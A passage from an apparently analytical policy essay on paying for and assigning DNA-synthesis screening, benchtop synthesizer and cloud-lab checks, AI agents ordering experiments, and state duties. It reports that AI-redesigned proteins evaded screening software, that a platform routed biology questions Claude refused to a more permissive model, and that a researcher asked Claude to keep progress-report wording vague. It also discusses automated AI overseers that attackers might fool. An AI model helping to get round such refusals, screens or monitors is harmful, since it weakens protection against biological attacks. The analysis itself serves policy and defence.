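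An invented example shows how the cost varies with the size of the firm. The small DNA firm with twelve staff fills 10,000 orders a year at an average price of $200, and screening them would cost it $80,000. Software flags 1% of the orders, and each flagged order takes a reviewer two hours at $100 an hour, which comes to $20,000 a year. The other $60,000 is the fixed cost of connecting the software, checking customers and keeping records. A large firm fills a million orders a year at the same price. Its fixed costs are ten times as high, but it spreads them over a hundred times as many orders.

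| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a year | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Software, customer checks and records | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Flagged orders | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cost of reviewing them | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total cost of screening | $80,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Cost per order | $8.00 | $2.60 |
| Share of a $200 price | 4% | 1.3% |
| Share if the price falls to $100 | 8% | 2.6% |

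Both firms spend $2 an order on expert review, but fixed costs come to $6 an order at the small firm and 60 cents at the large one. The large firm can also afford better software to reduce the number of alerts. If that software cost $500,000 a year and halved the number of flagged orders, it would save the large firm $1 million in review costs and the small firm only $10,000. If the price of DNA halves and the cost of screening an order stays the same, screening takes up twice as large a share of each firm's revenue.

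The small firm would also have trouble staffing this work, which the table doesn't show. Its 100 flagged orders need only 200 hours of expert time a year, or about five weeks' work. Few qualified people would take such a small job, so the firm has to hire someone it doesn't have enough work for, pay a consultant, or give the task to a scientist who is busy making DNA.

AI might change these figures. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, at least as accurately. If every order needed a new check, this would reduce the cost from 7–20% of the price of a typical gene-length order ($70 to $210) to 0.6–1.7%. The comparison covers checks on customers, such as looking up their publications and employers, but not the judgement about whether a flagged sequence is dangerous. Still, it suggests that the fixed part of a small firm's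 costs could fall.

Clear rules would also help. Hovde and colleagues report that nearly all the suppliers and scientists they interviewed named uncertainty about what is adequate as the biggest cost of screening. An uncertain supplier may review too much and lose business, or review too little and be blamed later. Similarly, IFP says that suppliers check sequences against different databases because no government has written a sufficiently detailed standard.

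### Why careful firms want their rivals bound

If the small firm adds its $8 to the price, a customer can pay $208 and perhaps wait for a review, or pay $200 to a rival that ships the same day. Screening doesn't improve the DNA, so the customer has no selfish reason to pay more. IFP adds that the supplier also gains little privately from screening, particularly if nobody could trace misused DNA back to it.

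Jason Gammack, who signed the June letter, runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA manufacturer that screens its orders. He writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away revenue, and that a provider that skips it may win the order. He therefore wants a single federal standard with audits and consequences. The 2026 screening policy reduces this disadvantage for suppliers with federally funded customers, but NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening.

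The horsepox project shows how a DNA supplier with strict standards can lose a sale to one with looser standards. Twist Bioscience's director of biosecurity told KBIA that his company would not have been comfortable making the DNA, which the scientists bought from another supplier. The project was legitimate research, so Twist's stricter standard may not have prevented any harm here.

Suppliers have other reasons to want a rule. Epstein and colleagues write that seven suppliers formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for sensible and well-defined regulation, because they feared badly designed laws. A 2004 law against making the smallpox virus was so broad that suppliers worried they might accidentally break it by filling a harmless order. Hovde and colleagues add that a near miss could damage the reputation of every supplier, including those that had screened carefully.

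Large suppliers may instead want a rule because it will hurt small ones. The invented figures give this some support. Even if everyone has to screen, the small firm spends $5.40 more per order than the large one, which is a lot when customers are comparing prices for ordinary DNA.

Hovde and colleagues consider the risk small. Four companies came to control much of the bulk market by manufacturing at scale, while smaller firms tend to sell long or difficult sequences at higher prices. For a specialised order that sells for $2,000, the small firm's $8 would be only 0.4% of the price. Small firms that work closely with each customer could also document the checks they already do instead of buying an elaborate system. This is a good answer for specialised firms, but less so for small firms that sell ordinary genes. Two of the paper's three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation,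 an advocacy group, and the paper openly argues for a mandate.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also support a mandate but take seriously the risk that it could favor larger firms, which have more capacity to comply. They want more independent companies that screen on behalf of suppliers, and public standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. A small firm could then buy screening instead of building its own department. This wouldn't remove the large firms' advantage, but it could make it much smaller than $5.40.

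### Customers, taxpayers and free tools

If every supplier had to screen, the simplest way to pay for it would be for suppliers to include the cost in their prices. IFP compares this with American air travel, where each passenger pays $5.60 per one-way trip towards security, about 2% of the average domestic fare, and few notice. Customers would pay for screening roughly in proportion to how much DNA they buy, and suppliers would have a reason to find cheaper ways to screen.

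The cost of screening DNA, however, varies between suppliers, while the airline fee is the same whichever company the passenger chooses. A flat fee on every order could copy the airline system. In the invented example, a fee of $3 an order would raise $3.03 million from the two firms. The fund could repay their combined screening costs of $2.68 million and have $350,000 left for maintaining shared databases. It would have to pay a standard amount for each properly reviewed order, though, because a firm that could reclaim whatever it spent would have no reason to be efficient.

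Some people may think it unfair that honest researchers, who are not the danger, would pay these higher prices. But many of them would not be spending their own money. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the federal government funds about 75% of American life-sciences research. That looks high, given how much drug companies spend, but even if the share were much smaller, taxpayers would pay for a good part of any price rise through research grants.

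Taxpayers could also pay directly, since screening would make the whole public safer. IFP and Hovde and colleagues both cite a British analysis that found £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, and IFP puts the net gain at £150 million a year over 20 years. The estimated benefits depend heavily on how much screening reduces the chance of a pandemic, which nobody can measure. If the benefits are proportional to this reduction, screening would break even at 29% of the reduction the analysts assumed. That is a reasonable margin, but estimates of the danger can differ by far more.

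Governments would need to inspect any suppliers they funded, so they could spend public money more usefully on things that every supplier needs. Hovde and colleagues suggest that the American government share its list of institutions registered to handle dangerous pathogens with approved screening companies, which could then exempt researchers at those institutions from repeated checks. This would save reviewers a great deal of time at little public expense. It would also reduce scrutiny of people with both skill and access to dangerous pathogens, so the exemption should probably cover routine paperwork but not screening of the DNA sequence ordered.

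Charities and nonprofit groups already pay for some shared tools. SecureDNA screens orders free of charge worldwide, and the nonprofit IBBIS gives away its own screening software. IFP concludes that no supplier in 2026 can credibly claim that sequence screening is too expensive. But Hindustan Times stresses that free software still costs money to use. Somebody must connect it to the ordering system, judge the orders it flags, protect customers' secrets and keep records that an auditor can read. If software licences made up $15,000 of the small firm's $80,000, a free tool would still leave it with $65,000 to pay.

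Small firms would save more by sharing experts. Fifty firms like the one in the example would together have 5,000 flagged orders a year, which would take 10,000 hours to review, or enough work for about six full-time experts. The Hindustan Times article proposes something similar for India, a public service that would help small suppliers run open-source screening, with a separate body to check that the screening works. The separation matters because an agency checking screening it had helped run would have a reason to judge it leniently.

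### Who pays for upkeep

Screening software needs constant updating because researchers find new sequences to screen for, AI tools produce designs that resemble known threats less closely, and testers find gaps. In October 2025 a study in Science showed that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests. Screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared, Hindustan Times reports. Each fix takes skilled labour, and suppliers then have to install it.

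Much of this work has so far depended on voluntary effort and funding. According to Epstein and colleagues, the 2006 consortium worked with the FBI on a way for companies to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, runs on members' dues and, as ChinaTalk points out, has no power to audit or penalise anyone. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, using philanthropic money and, increasingly, members' dues. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security.

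The 2026 screening policy gives NIST much of the work. It must write the standards for screening and customer checks, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the screening software and the suppliers. NTI notes that these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, says NIST has a lot to do in a very short time and is not certain to get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to add a huge amount of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Neither NIST's budget nor the suppliers' accounts include the cost of that work.

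Delay at NIST could therefore weaken everybody else's work. Suppliers that serve federally funded researchers must use screening software that NIST has verified. If NIST can't afford to test the software properly, it may have to delay the policy or approve software after a superficial check. An out-of-date list would be even harder to notice, because a supplier could screen every order against it correctly and still miss what a current one would have caught.

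Congress could fund NIST directly, which is the best solution because every supplier and customer depends on the same standards. But an annual budget is an unreliable way to fund a permanent task. Suppliers could instead pay fees for testing, as American drug companies do when they seek government approval for a medicine. The fees would have to vary with sales, since a flat charge would fall hardest on the small firms that already pay most per order. NIST would also need protection from the suppliers whose fees it depended on, since they might prefer an easy test.

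### What AI companies might pay

The invented cost example makes a strong case for AI developers to contribute to the cost of screening. Raising the share of attempts that screening stops from 50% to 90% cost suppliers an extra $8 million and saved developers $40 million. Developers could pay the whole $8 million and, on paper, still be $32 million better off. The complaint that they are passing the burden on to suppliers would then lose most of its force.

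The companies would save less than that, because the cost of safeguards in the example included the losses of honest researchers whose requests a filter blocks, and developers don't pay for those. A developer might also keep strict filters for other reasons, such as its own thresholds or fear of scandal. Better screening could therefore be worth much less to a developer than to the scientists who use its models.

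AI companies shouldn't pay for everything either. DNA suppliers were screening orders long before chatbots could discuss virology, and the June signatories say the case for screening doesn't depend on AI. That explains why they ask nothing of AI companies, but it also suggests dividing the bill according to what AI has changed. The clearest example is the cost of recognising AI-designed sequences, which hardly existed before developers built the design tools. If AI really can cut the cost of vetting a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, a developer could also let small suppliers use its hosted model for vetting free of charge, at little expense to itself.

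AI companies could help pay for screening through grants or a compulsory levy. Grants could start immediately, without legislation. But each company benefits from better screening whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A grant can also end when a budget is cut or a new executive loses interest. A levy would be more dependable but harder to design. One based on revenue would fall mostly on uses unrelated to biology, and one based on computing power would miss most biological design tools. Any levy would also be hard to collect from foreign companies and from groups that give their models away, even though open models are among the best reasons for strong screening.

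IFP, Hovde and colleagues, and Mehta and Hopkins all discuss how to pay for better screening. The sources of money they name or propose are philanthropies, industry dues, public spending, tax incentives and the suppliers themselves, but not AI companies. AI companies may be giving privately, and Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a credential that researchers could use with both AI platforms and DNA suppliers, which would require the companies' cooperation but not necessarily their money. Still, the executives who signed the June letter could have pledged a sum in it but did not.

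If AI developers do contribute money, it should go to a body that neither they nor the DNA suppliers control. Otherwise, a developer that has promised to relax its filters once screening is good enough would be paying the people who decide when screening is good enough.

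## Equipment makers and laboratories for hire

The case for giving DNA suppliers the main duty depends on their receiving orders, which let them see the sequence and the customer before they ship anything. A customer with a benchtop synthesizer makes the DNA in-house, so no supplier receives an order for it. A cloud lab does receive orders, but it sells work instead of material and may not know what the work is for.

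### Three places to check a benchtop machine

Chan and colleagues point out that a laboratory that makes its own DNA also avoids monitoring across orders. To replace a supplier's checks, the machine's maker could be required to run checks when it sells the machine, the machine's software could be required to check each job, or the owner could be made responsible.

Checking buyers at the time of sale takes the least work, since the maker investigates each buyer only once. But a synthesizer may last for years, during which students and visitors use it and the owner may sell it. The maker also cannot tell from a buyer's good standing what sequences people will later make.

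The American framework of 2024, which the 2026 screening policy replaced, extended the maker's duty beyond the sale. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, makers had to verify the buyer and its institution, and confirm that the institution would help restrict the synthesizer to legitimate users. They also had to track the synthesizer if it might pass to someone else, and sell their proprietary reagents, the chemicals it runs on, only to legitimate customers. The reagent rule is clever because a synthesizer is useless without reagents, whoever owns it, but the rule fails if another company sells compatible chemicals.

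Checking each job on a synthesizer is the closest equivalent to a supplier's screening, because the software has access to the sequence, but it is harder to do well in a customer's building. The software needs regular updates and has to resist an owner's attempts to bypass it. Someone also has to review flagged jobs. A DNA firm has its own reviewers, but a synthesizer's owner can't be trusted to clear a suspicious job, since the owner may be the one misusing the machine. The maker or a screening company therefore has to provide the reviewers, and a scientist who bought the machine for speed may have to wait for them.

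The equipment's owner controls who enters the room and can log what each person makes. The US health department's guidance, as ASPR summarises it, also recommends that everyone who handles sequences of concern keep records of transfers. These duties help against a dishonest student or visitor but do nothing if the owner is the attacker, so they can only supplement the other checks.

### What the 2026 policy chose

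The main check in the 2026 policy applies to each job. NTI explains that a machine must refuse any job that a NIST-verified screener has not authorised. A maker that wants federally funded customers therefore has to build machines that can refuse jobs, but someone else decides which ones. This division is sensible because a maker that wrote its own screening rules would be tempted to make them lenient.

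The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some laboratories keep equipment off the internet for security, and others have unreliable connections. Conditions that are too loose would make offline use an easy way around screening, but overly strict ones would give laboratories a reason to keep their old machines. One possible compromise is for the machine to screen jobs against a stored copy of the database that expires after a few weeks, then send a record of those jobs when it reconnects.

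Equipment makers have had little time to prepare under settled rules. The 2024 framework required built-in screening from 13 October 2026, about three weeks before the new policy replaced it. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that a presidential order in May 2025 had already left the framework's status uncertain. Makers that spent money on screening in that period had to guess what the government would eventually require.

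The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. A maker might still sell them the same machine it sells to federally funded buyers, since designing two versions costs more than designing one, but that reason doesn't apply to a maker with no federally funded customers. NTI wants Congress to require verified screening from every benchtop manufacturer selling to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer.

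### Machines already in use

Gronvall pointed out that the 2026 policy does nothing about the machines that laboratories already own. 王 adds that it encourages but does not require makers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Presumably the maker would pay for any discount and the owner would pay the rest.

A voluntary trade-in scheme would probably retire mostly machines whose owners were already careful. Suppose a new synthesizer costs $50,000 and the maker gives a $15,000 credit for an old one. The owner would pay $35,000 for a machine that does the same job with more restrictions. A university worried about its federal grants might accept, but an owner who wanted to avoid screening would not, and neither would a small company whose old machine still works well.

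The maker, the owners or taxpayers could each reasonably be asked to pay for replacing the old machines. The maker profited from selling them, but it broke no rule and may no longer exist. Owners benefit from using them, but they bought them legally and would be paying for the public's safety. If safety is the reason for replacing working machines early, taxpayers have the strongest reason to pay, though replacing 1,000 machines at once would cost $50 million at the invented price of $50,000 each.

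Concentrating on machines that are being resold would be much cheaper, and it would address the risk that a resale can pass a machine to someone who was never checked. If 5% of the 1,000 machines came up for sale each year at $10,000 each, a public fund could buy them all for $500,000 a year. The fund would miss private sales that nobody reported, so owners would also need a duty to tell the maker before selling.

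The reagent rule in the 2024 framework would cost even less. It applied to people whose machines predated the framework and whom the maker had never checked. Gronvall reads the 2026 policy as covering only new machines, so the rule may have lapsed. Restoring it would cover existing machines without anyone replacing them, at least where the maker is the only source of the reagents.

Very few people are working on any of this. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio say that securing benchtop synthesizers is necessary to their plan for DNA security, but that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

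### What a cloud lab can see

Cloud labs could matter a great deal because they sell the hands-on skill that beginners lack. In the Boston laboratory trial, many people with a correct plan still failed to carry it out. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this skill a traditional safeguard against misuse and warn that AI combined with automated laboratories may let untrusted people bypass it.

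The operator of a cloud lab has an unusually exact record of the work each customer orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) described how Transcriptic, an early cloud lab, translated every step of an experiment into machine-readable code. The code specifies volumes, temperatures and times, whereas an ordinary contract laboratory may have only an email and a conversation to go on. But the code may not reveal the customer's purpose, because the same steps can serve a vaccine project or an attack.

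Laboratories for hire have reason to check who the customer is, why they want the work done, what material it involves and what the experiment would do. Identity is the easiest to check, since a laboratory can verify a customer much as a DNA supplier does. Purpose is harder to establish, because a customer can lie and an honest drug company may keep its plans secret for commercial reasons. The laboratory could instead ask whether the customer's institution has approved the project, and insist on an answer only when the work involves a pathogen or toxin.

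A laboratory for hire could accept DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and refuse or test any sample it cannot identify. Most customers doing routine work would hardly notice these checks.

The experiment itself is the hardest part to judge. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on safety in automated laboratories, reports that platforms such as Emerald Cloud Lab authenticate users and check their commands against authorised experiment definitions. This works well for standard procedures, but somebody must first authorise a new experiment.

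Checking steps one at a time is not enough. Mathew notes in *OmnyraCloud* that a series of harmless-looking steps can serve a dangerous aim without using any synthetic DNA, so sequence screening would find nothing. Mathew's software uses a language model to assess the whole protocol. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar tool, built at a hackathon, that maps how the steps connect and applies configurable rules. Both are prototypes, so they are evidence that such software can be built, but not that it would catch a careful attacker. Neither could judge steps that the customer carries out somewhere else.

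### The rules for cloud labs now

American rules have mostly treated cloud labs as customers of DNA suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, a cloud lab that did not sell DNA had the duties of a buyer, according to the Johns Hopkins table. The supplier would check the lab, which would usually pass, but the supplier might not know who had commissioned the work. The framework told suppliers to ask whether a customer was the end user or would pass the material on, but a cloud lab that used the DNA itself on a client's instructions might honestly answer that it was the end user. The obvious remedy is for the lab to check its client and name the client to the supplier.

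The 2026 policy applies to organisations that receive federal life-sciences money directly or through another recipient. A laboratory that sells the same service to many clients may count as an ordinary vendor and so fall outside the policy. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research that Nextgov reported may not cover such a laboratory either, unless it counts among the researchers, institutions and funders that the policy makes accountable.

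Export controls are no better suited to cloud labs. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, describes these labs as a new business model that makes the controls difficult to apply. Export controls mostly restrict shipments of equipment and transfers of technology, but a foreign customer can use a cloud lab's equipment without anyone shipping it.

Cloud labs do not seem to have a voluntary code comparable to the one DNA suppliers follow through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and individual companies decide what to check. Monrad and colleagues announced in November 2026 that Sentinel Bio was starting a programme on automated and conventional laboratories for hire, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

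This gap may be less urgent than it sounds. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that biosecurity has too little money and attention to spend on exaggerated risks. If there are only a few cloud labs, a code would need few signatures but would protect against fewer attacks. A code covering only automated laboratories would also miss conventional ones that do the same work with human staff, so it would be better to base the duty on the service sold.

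### When an AI agent places the order

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. If an agent designs an experiment and sends it to an automated laboratory, the robots may start before anyone has read the design. The joint project between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks is the best-documented example.

The project concerned cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of cells instead of living cells. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, and that testing the 36,000 mixtures took six rounds and 580 plates. The model designed the mixtures and interpreted the results, while Ginkgo's machines did the physical work. The mixtures produced a harmless fluorescent protein that laboratories use as a benchmark.

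The customer is easy to identify in this case. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo Bioworks told R&D World that the two companies discussed which problem to tackle, and that people then chose the scientific direction and set the experimental constraints. Ginkgo knew exactly what the work was for. It also gained from the result, since it announced that it was selling the improved reaction mix.

Suppose instead that a small company subscribes to an AI agent, asks it to improve the yield of a protein, and lets it send designs to a laboratory that has never dealt with the company. The laboratory should treat the company as its customer, because the company set the goal and pays the bill. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that responsibility in automated science can mostly follow current practice, in which an institution is liable for its workers' negligence. They add that it must always be clear which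 person or AI system took each action, and why. The laboratory should therefore refuse an agent's order unless it can trace the order to a person or organisation it has checked.

| Case | Customer | Who could check the design before the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo's project | The two companies as partners | Staff of either company |
| A company using an agent that its developer hosts | The company | The company and the developer |
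| A person running an open-weight agent | That person | Only that person |

The user should set limits on what the agent may order, and a developer that hosts the agent should refuse dangerous designs, because it can see the goal as well as the order. But a laboratory often can't tell which model produced a design, and with an open-weight agent there may be no developer's check. The laboratory therefore has to check every order itself, though a developer's assurance might justify a quicker review.

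The number of experiments makes human review harder. Reviewing 36,000 mixtures at two minutes each would take one person 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks. Tomašev and colleagues worry that human oversight may not keep up, and that reviewers may simply accept what a machine recommends. But the mixtures in the Ginkgo project were all variations on one recipe, so a reviewer could approve a list of ingredients and maximum amounts once, and software could reject anything outside it.

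The limits have to be explicit, because an agent may try anything they allow. A member of the team told Scientific American that when they gave GPT-5 access to new reagents, it tried to use as many as it could. That was harmless, but the same behaviour would be worrying if the available materials included something dangerous.

Approving a range of experiments in advance suits a self-driving laboratory, which chooses and runs experiments within a defined domain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes this from an AI Scientist, which also forms and revises its own hypotheses. Those hypotheses could justify leaving the approved range, and each departure would need a new review.

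### Independent screening of agents' requests

Several papers propose automatic checks on AI agents, differing mainly in where the check happens. *BioFirewall* (2026) would screen an agent's plan at the design stage and issue a "passport" if it passes. Laboratories could then accept the passport instead of each repeating the check. But the system assumes the plan is accurate, so it can't detect a wrongly described experiment. It also doesn't cover what the laboratory does after the passport is issued.

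Tomašev and colleagues propose checking each design when the agent submits it to a cloud lab. An independent AI overseer would predict what the requested sequence does, as well as compare it with known threats. If the predicted danger exceeded a set limit, the order would stop automatically and go to human reviewers. They concede that attackers may be able to fool such a predictor, and recommend using several models that developers keep updating.

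*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) would place the check in the laboratory's own software. An automatic reviewer would detect when a protocol involves making DNA or RNA and send it for screening. This check comes closest to examining what the robots will actually do, but the company running it would lose money whenever it refused a job.

For that reason, the overseer should be independent of the laboratory. It should also be independent of the agent's developer, because a developer wants its agent to be useful, and an overseer built on the same model as the agent might well make the same mistakes. The laboratory still needs a check. The best arrangement is probably for an outside screener to approve the plan and for the laboratory's software to confirm that its commands match the approved plan.

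Tomašev and colleagues also want desktop synthesizers to run only jobs that carry a signed authorisation from a certified source, since an agent could otherwise send its request to an unsupervised machine. The 2026 policy now requires much the same of new machines that federally funded researchers buy. A parallel rule would bar cloud labs from running a client's protocol until a verified screener had authorised it.

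Such a rule would be hard to apply immediately. NIST can test a sequence screener against a list of sequences of concern, but no comparable list exists for experiments. The government's categories of high-risk research can guide a human reviewer, but they are probably too broad for software to apply reliably. Cloud labs could start by checking customers' identities and materials, which DNA suppliers already know how to do, and by requiring a qualified person to approve any experiment outside their standard procedures.

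## What falls to governments, and how warnings reach them

A company can refuse a customer, close an account or cancel an experiment, but it can't search the customer's home, listen to their calls or detain them for questioning. If one firm turns an attacker away, the attacker can try others until the authorities find out. Governments also hold secrets that companies aren't allowed to see, and they pay for services, such as disease surveillance, that nobody could sell at a profit.

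### Work that only a state can do

Some attackers may never deal with a firm that checks anything. A group with trained staff, an open-weight model and a private laboratory would leave few commercial records, and investigators would most likely find it through informants, intercepted messages or a foreign intelligence service. In the United States, the FBI investigates such groups at home and can make arrests, while the intelligence agencies look for them abroad. Governments are also responsible for identifying who carried out an attack. A report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, listed by Homeland Security News Wire, finds that methods have improved since the anthrax letters of 2001 but that the country is still not fully ready to identify the next attacker.

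Border agents seize dangerous biological material, but Homeland Security Newswire attributes the American record more to luck than to design. Unlicensed laboratories have been discovered by accident, and some legitimate researchers deliberately avoid the transport rules because the paperwork slows them down. The government can be an unreliable guardian too, as when the Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad for years.

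Somebody also has to decide which sequences are dangerous. If each supplier decided for itself, the one with the shortest list would have the fewest delays, which would give it an advantage with customers. The 2026 screening policy therefore leaves the list to NIST, which has begun to test to what extent AI-designed sequences belong on it. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes an experiment with Microsoft and Twist Bioscience that used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. AI tools produced variants with a similar predicted shape, but the variants didn't necessarily still work, so a list that included every similar-looking variant would flag a lot of DNA for proteins that don't function. In a later project, NIST and its partners measured about 40,000 AI-designed enzyme variants in just over two months, which suggests that laboratory testing could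 keep up with the design tools, at least for enzymes.

Governments can also forbid whole lines of research, whereas an AI developer can only decline to help with them. According to an article by the NIH director, quoted by Nextgov, the White House policy of July 2026 rests partly on the principle that some categories of research, such as dangerous gain-of-function work, are too risky to pursue.

NIST tests suppliers as well as sequences. Every month since August 2025 it has provided 1,000 sequences, of which 200 should raise an alarm, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. To pass, a supplier must flag more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and get more than 75% of its answers right overall. If the second figure covers only the 400 graded sequences, a supplier could pass while wrongly flagging nearly half of the harmless ones. The low overall threshold is defensible because a missed threat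 is much worse than a false alarm, but someone has to deal with the false alarms. By July 2026 the median supplier caught about 97% of the dangerous sequences and got about 98% of its answers right. But the worst supplier could be doing much worse than the median, and careless suppliers probably don't volunteer for the test.

NIST's own purchases are closer to what an attacker would face. In June 2025 it ordered DNA containing fragments of smallpox and related viruses, which it uses to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. The supplier spotted the smallpox sequence and asked for more information about the customer, so NIST sent the same order to other suppliers. Of twelve orders, nine led to follow-up and three did not. The three were not necessarily failures, because a supplier may have judged the fragments safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate buyer. If a private tester ordered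 smallpox DNA without official backing, a supplier could not tell them from an attacker.

Other tests need classified knowledge. Knowing which steps real weapons programmes failed at helps testers judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon, but governments don't publish that information. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the government. CSIS wants it to evaluate specialised biological tools too, with support from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that tests AI for national-security risks. Governments can use classified knowledge to help companies without sharing it. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear warheads, helped Anthropic build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones. CSIS warned the same year that the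 administration's proposed budget cuts threatened both NIST and CAISI, and the screening policy has since given NIST more to do.

Britain divides the work in much the same way. Its AI Security Institute tests models, MI5 and the police pursue plots, and the UK Health Security Agency watches for outbreaks. Unlike the United States, which has no general duty to report such information, Britain makes it an offence to withhold information that a person knows or believes could help prevent an act of terrorism. This duty wouldn't cover much of what AI companies see, because a filter's alert rarely leads anyone to know or believe that an attack is coming.

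Mehta and Hopkins suggest that American rules on market access may spread DNA screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. No similar incentive will spread intelligence work or policing, which each state has to do on its own territory.

### Whatever the others miss

There is a good case that the state also has a duty to do whatever the companies leave undone. A DNA firm can close and a developer can give up control of a model by publishing it, but a government can't leave the market. It can tax everyone who gains from being safer and pass laws assigning duties that no one yet has. It also forbids people to protect themselves in the ways that might work best against a plot, such as searching a neighbour's garage, so it owes them protection in return.

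A government's residual duty has little effect unless companies have a way to report what they see, because the FBI, for example, can't follow up a conversation it has never heard of. A government that accepts the duty therefore has to set up a reporting channel and pay people to respond to the reports.

A residual duty might also make companies careless. A supplier that expects the FBI to look into every doubtful customer may ship the doubtful order and report it afterwards. This is a reason to be precise about the duty. The government owes it to the public, and it does not reduce the supplier's own duty.

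The hardest objection is that the state may be the danger. In four of the five biological cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the work had state funding or a link to a state laboratory. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, whose thousands of researchers mostly thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A government with such a programme won't investigate it. The residual duty then falls to other governments, which must rely on spies and diplomacy because the Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no inspectors.

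### Preparedness and prevention

Gigi Gronvall calls for more spending on preparedness, which fits her doubts about screening. Screening leaves some routes to a pathogen open, while vaccines, hospital capacity and surveillance help even when every earlier check has missed an attacker.

Another advantage of preparedness is that it doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk of attack. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker was so wide that a programme that is good value at the top of it may be a waste of money at the bottom. But natural epidemics are certain to come, so the same laboratories and vaccine factories would be worth at least part of their cost even without an attack.

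The 2001 anthrax letters are a fair example of what a response to an attack can do. Hindustan Times reports 22 infections, five deaths, 32,000 people on preventive antibiotics, and more than $200 million spent decontaminating postal buildings. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so health agencies could find the people at risk and treat them.

A virus that spreads quickly would be different. Suppose one infects 100 people on the first day and infections double every four days. It would reach 3,200 people after 20 days and about 102,000 after 40. Health workers would have 32 times as many people to trace and isolate on day 40 as on day 20, which is a strong argument for better surveillance. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* calls American outbreak detection too reactive. It recommends more sampling of wastewater and air, along with sequencing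 that can identify any genetic material in a patient's sample, so that doctors don't have to guess which germ to test for.

Even after early detection, a vaccine takes time to develop. After covid-19 the G7 countries endorsed a target of having one ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, whereas the first vaccines in 2020 took most of a year. At the invented rate, 100 days is 25 doublings, which would take the first 100 infections past three billion unless masks, distancing and closures slowed the spread. Preparedness works best against attacks that are limited anyway. It can't replace prevention for the agents that matter most, because a contagious one would kill many people before the response caught up.

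Screening also competes with vaccine factories and surveillance for money less than the argument suggests. If screening cost every American DNA supplier 4% of its sales, as it did the hypothetical small firm, the industry would pay about $64 million a year, less than a third of what it cost to clean the postal buildings once. Vaccine factories and surveillance cost far more, so a government would save very little towards them by cutting screening.

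### What AI companies have disclosed

Anthropic published its five biological cases in September 2026 and wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The chikungunya grant application that its filter blocked concerned work at a military research institute. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network, and told government authorities and other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. The platform's developer later changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model.

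The other cases were less clear-cut. One researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, though the filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. Another person had Claude Opus 5 write, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, mostly for therapeutic purposes, and the filters barely interfered. In one, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

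These cases are hard to interpret. Anthropic says that the people involved are working scientists and that it doesn't assert they meant harm, and it withheld the names of institutions and countries. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That goes well beyond what Anthropic claims. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company itself cautioned that work on a new vaccine could look a lot like work on a weapon. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian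 science.

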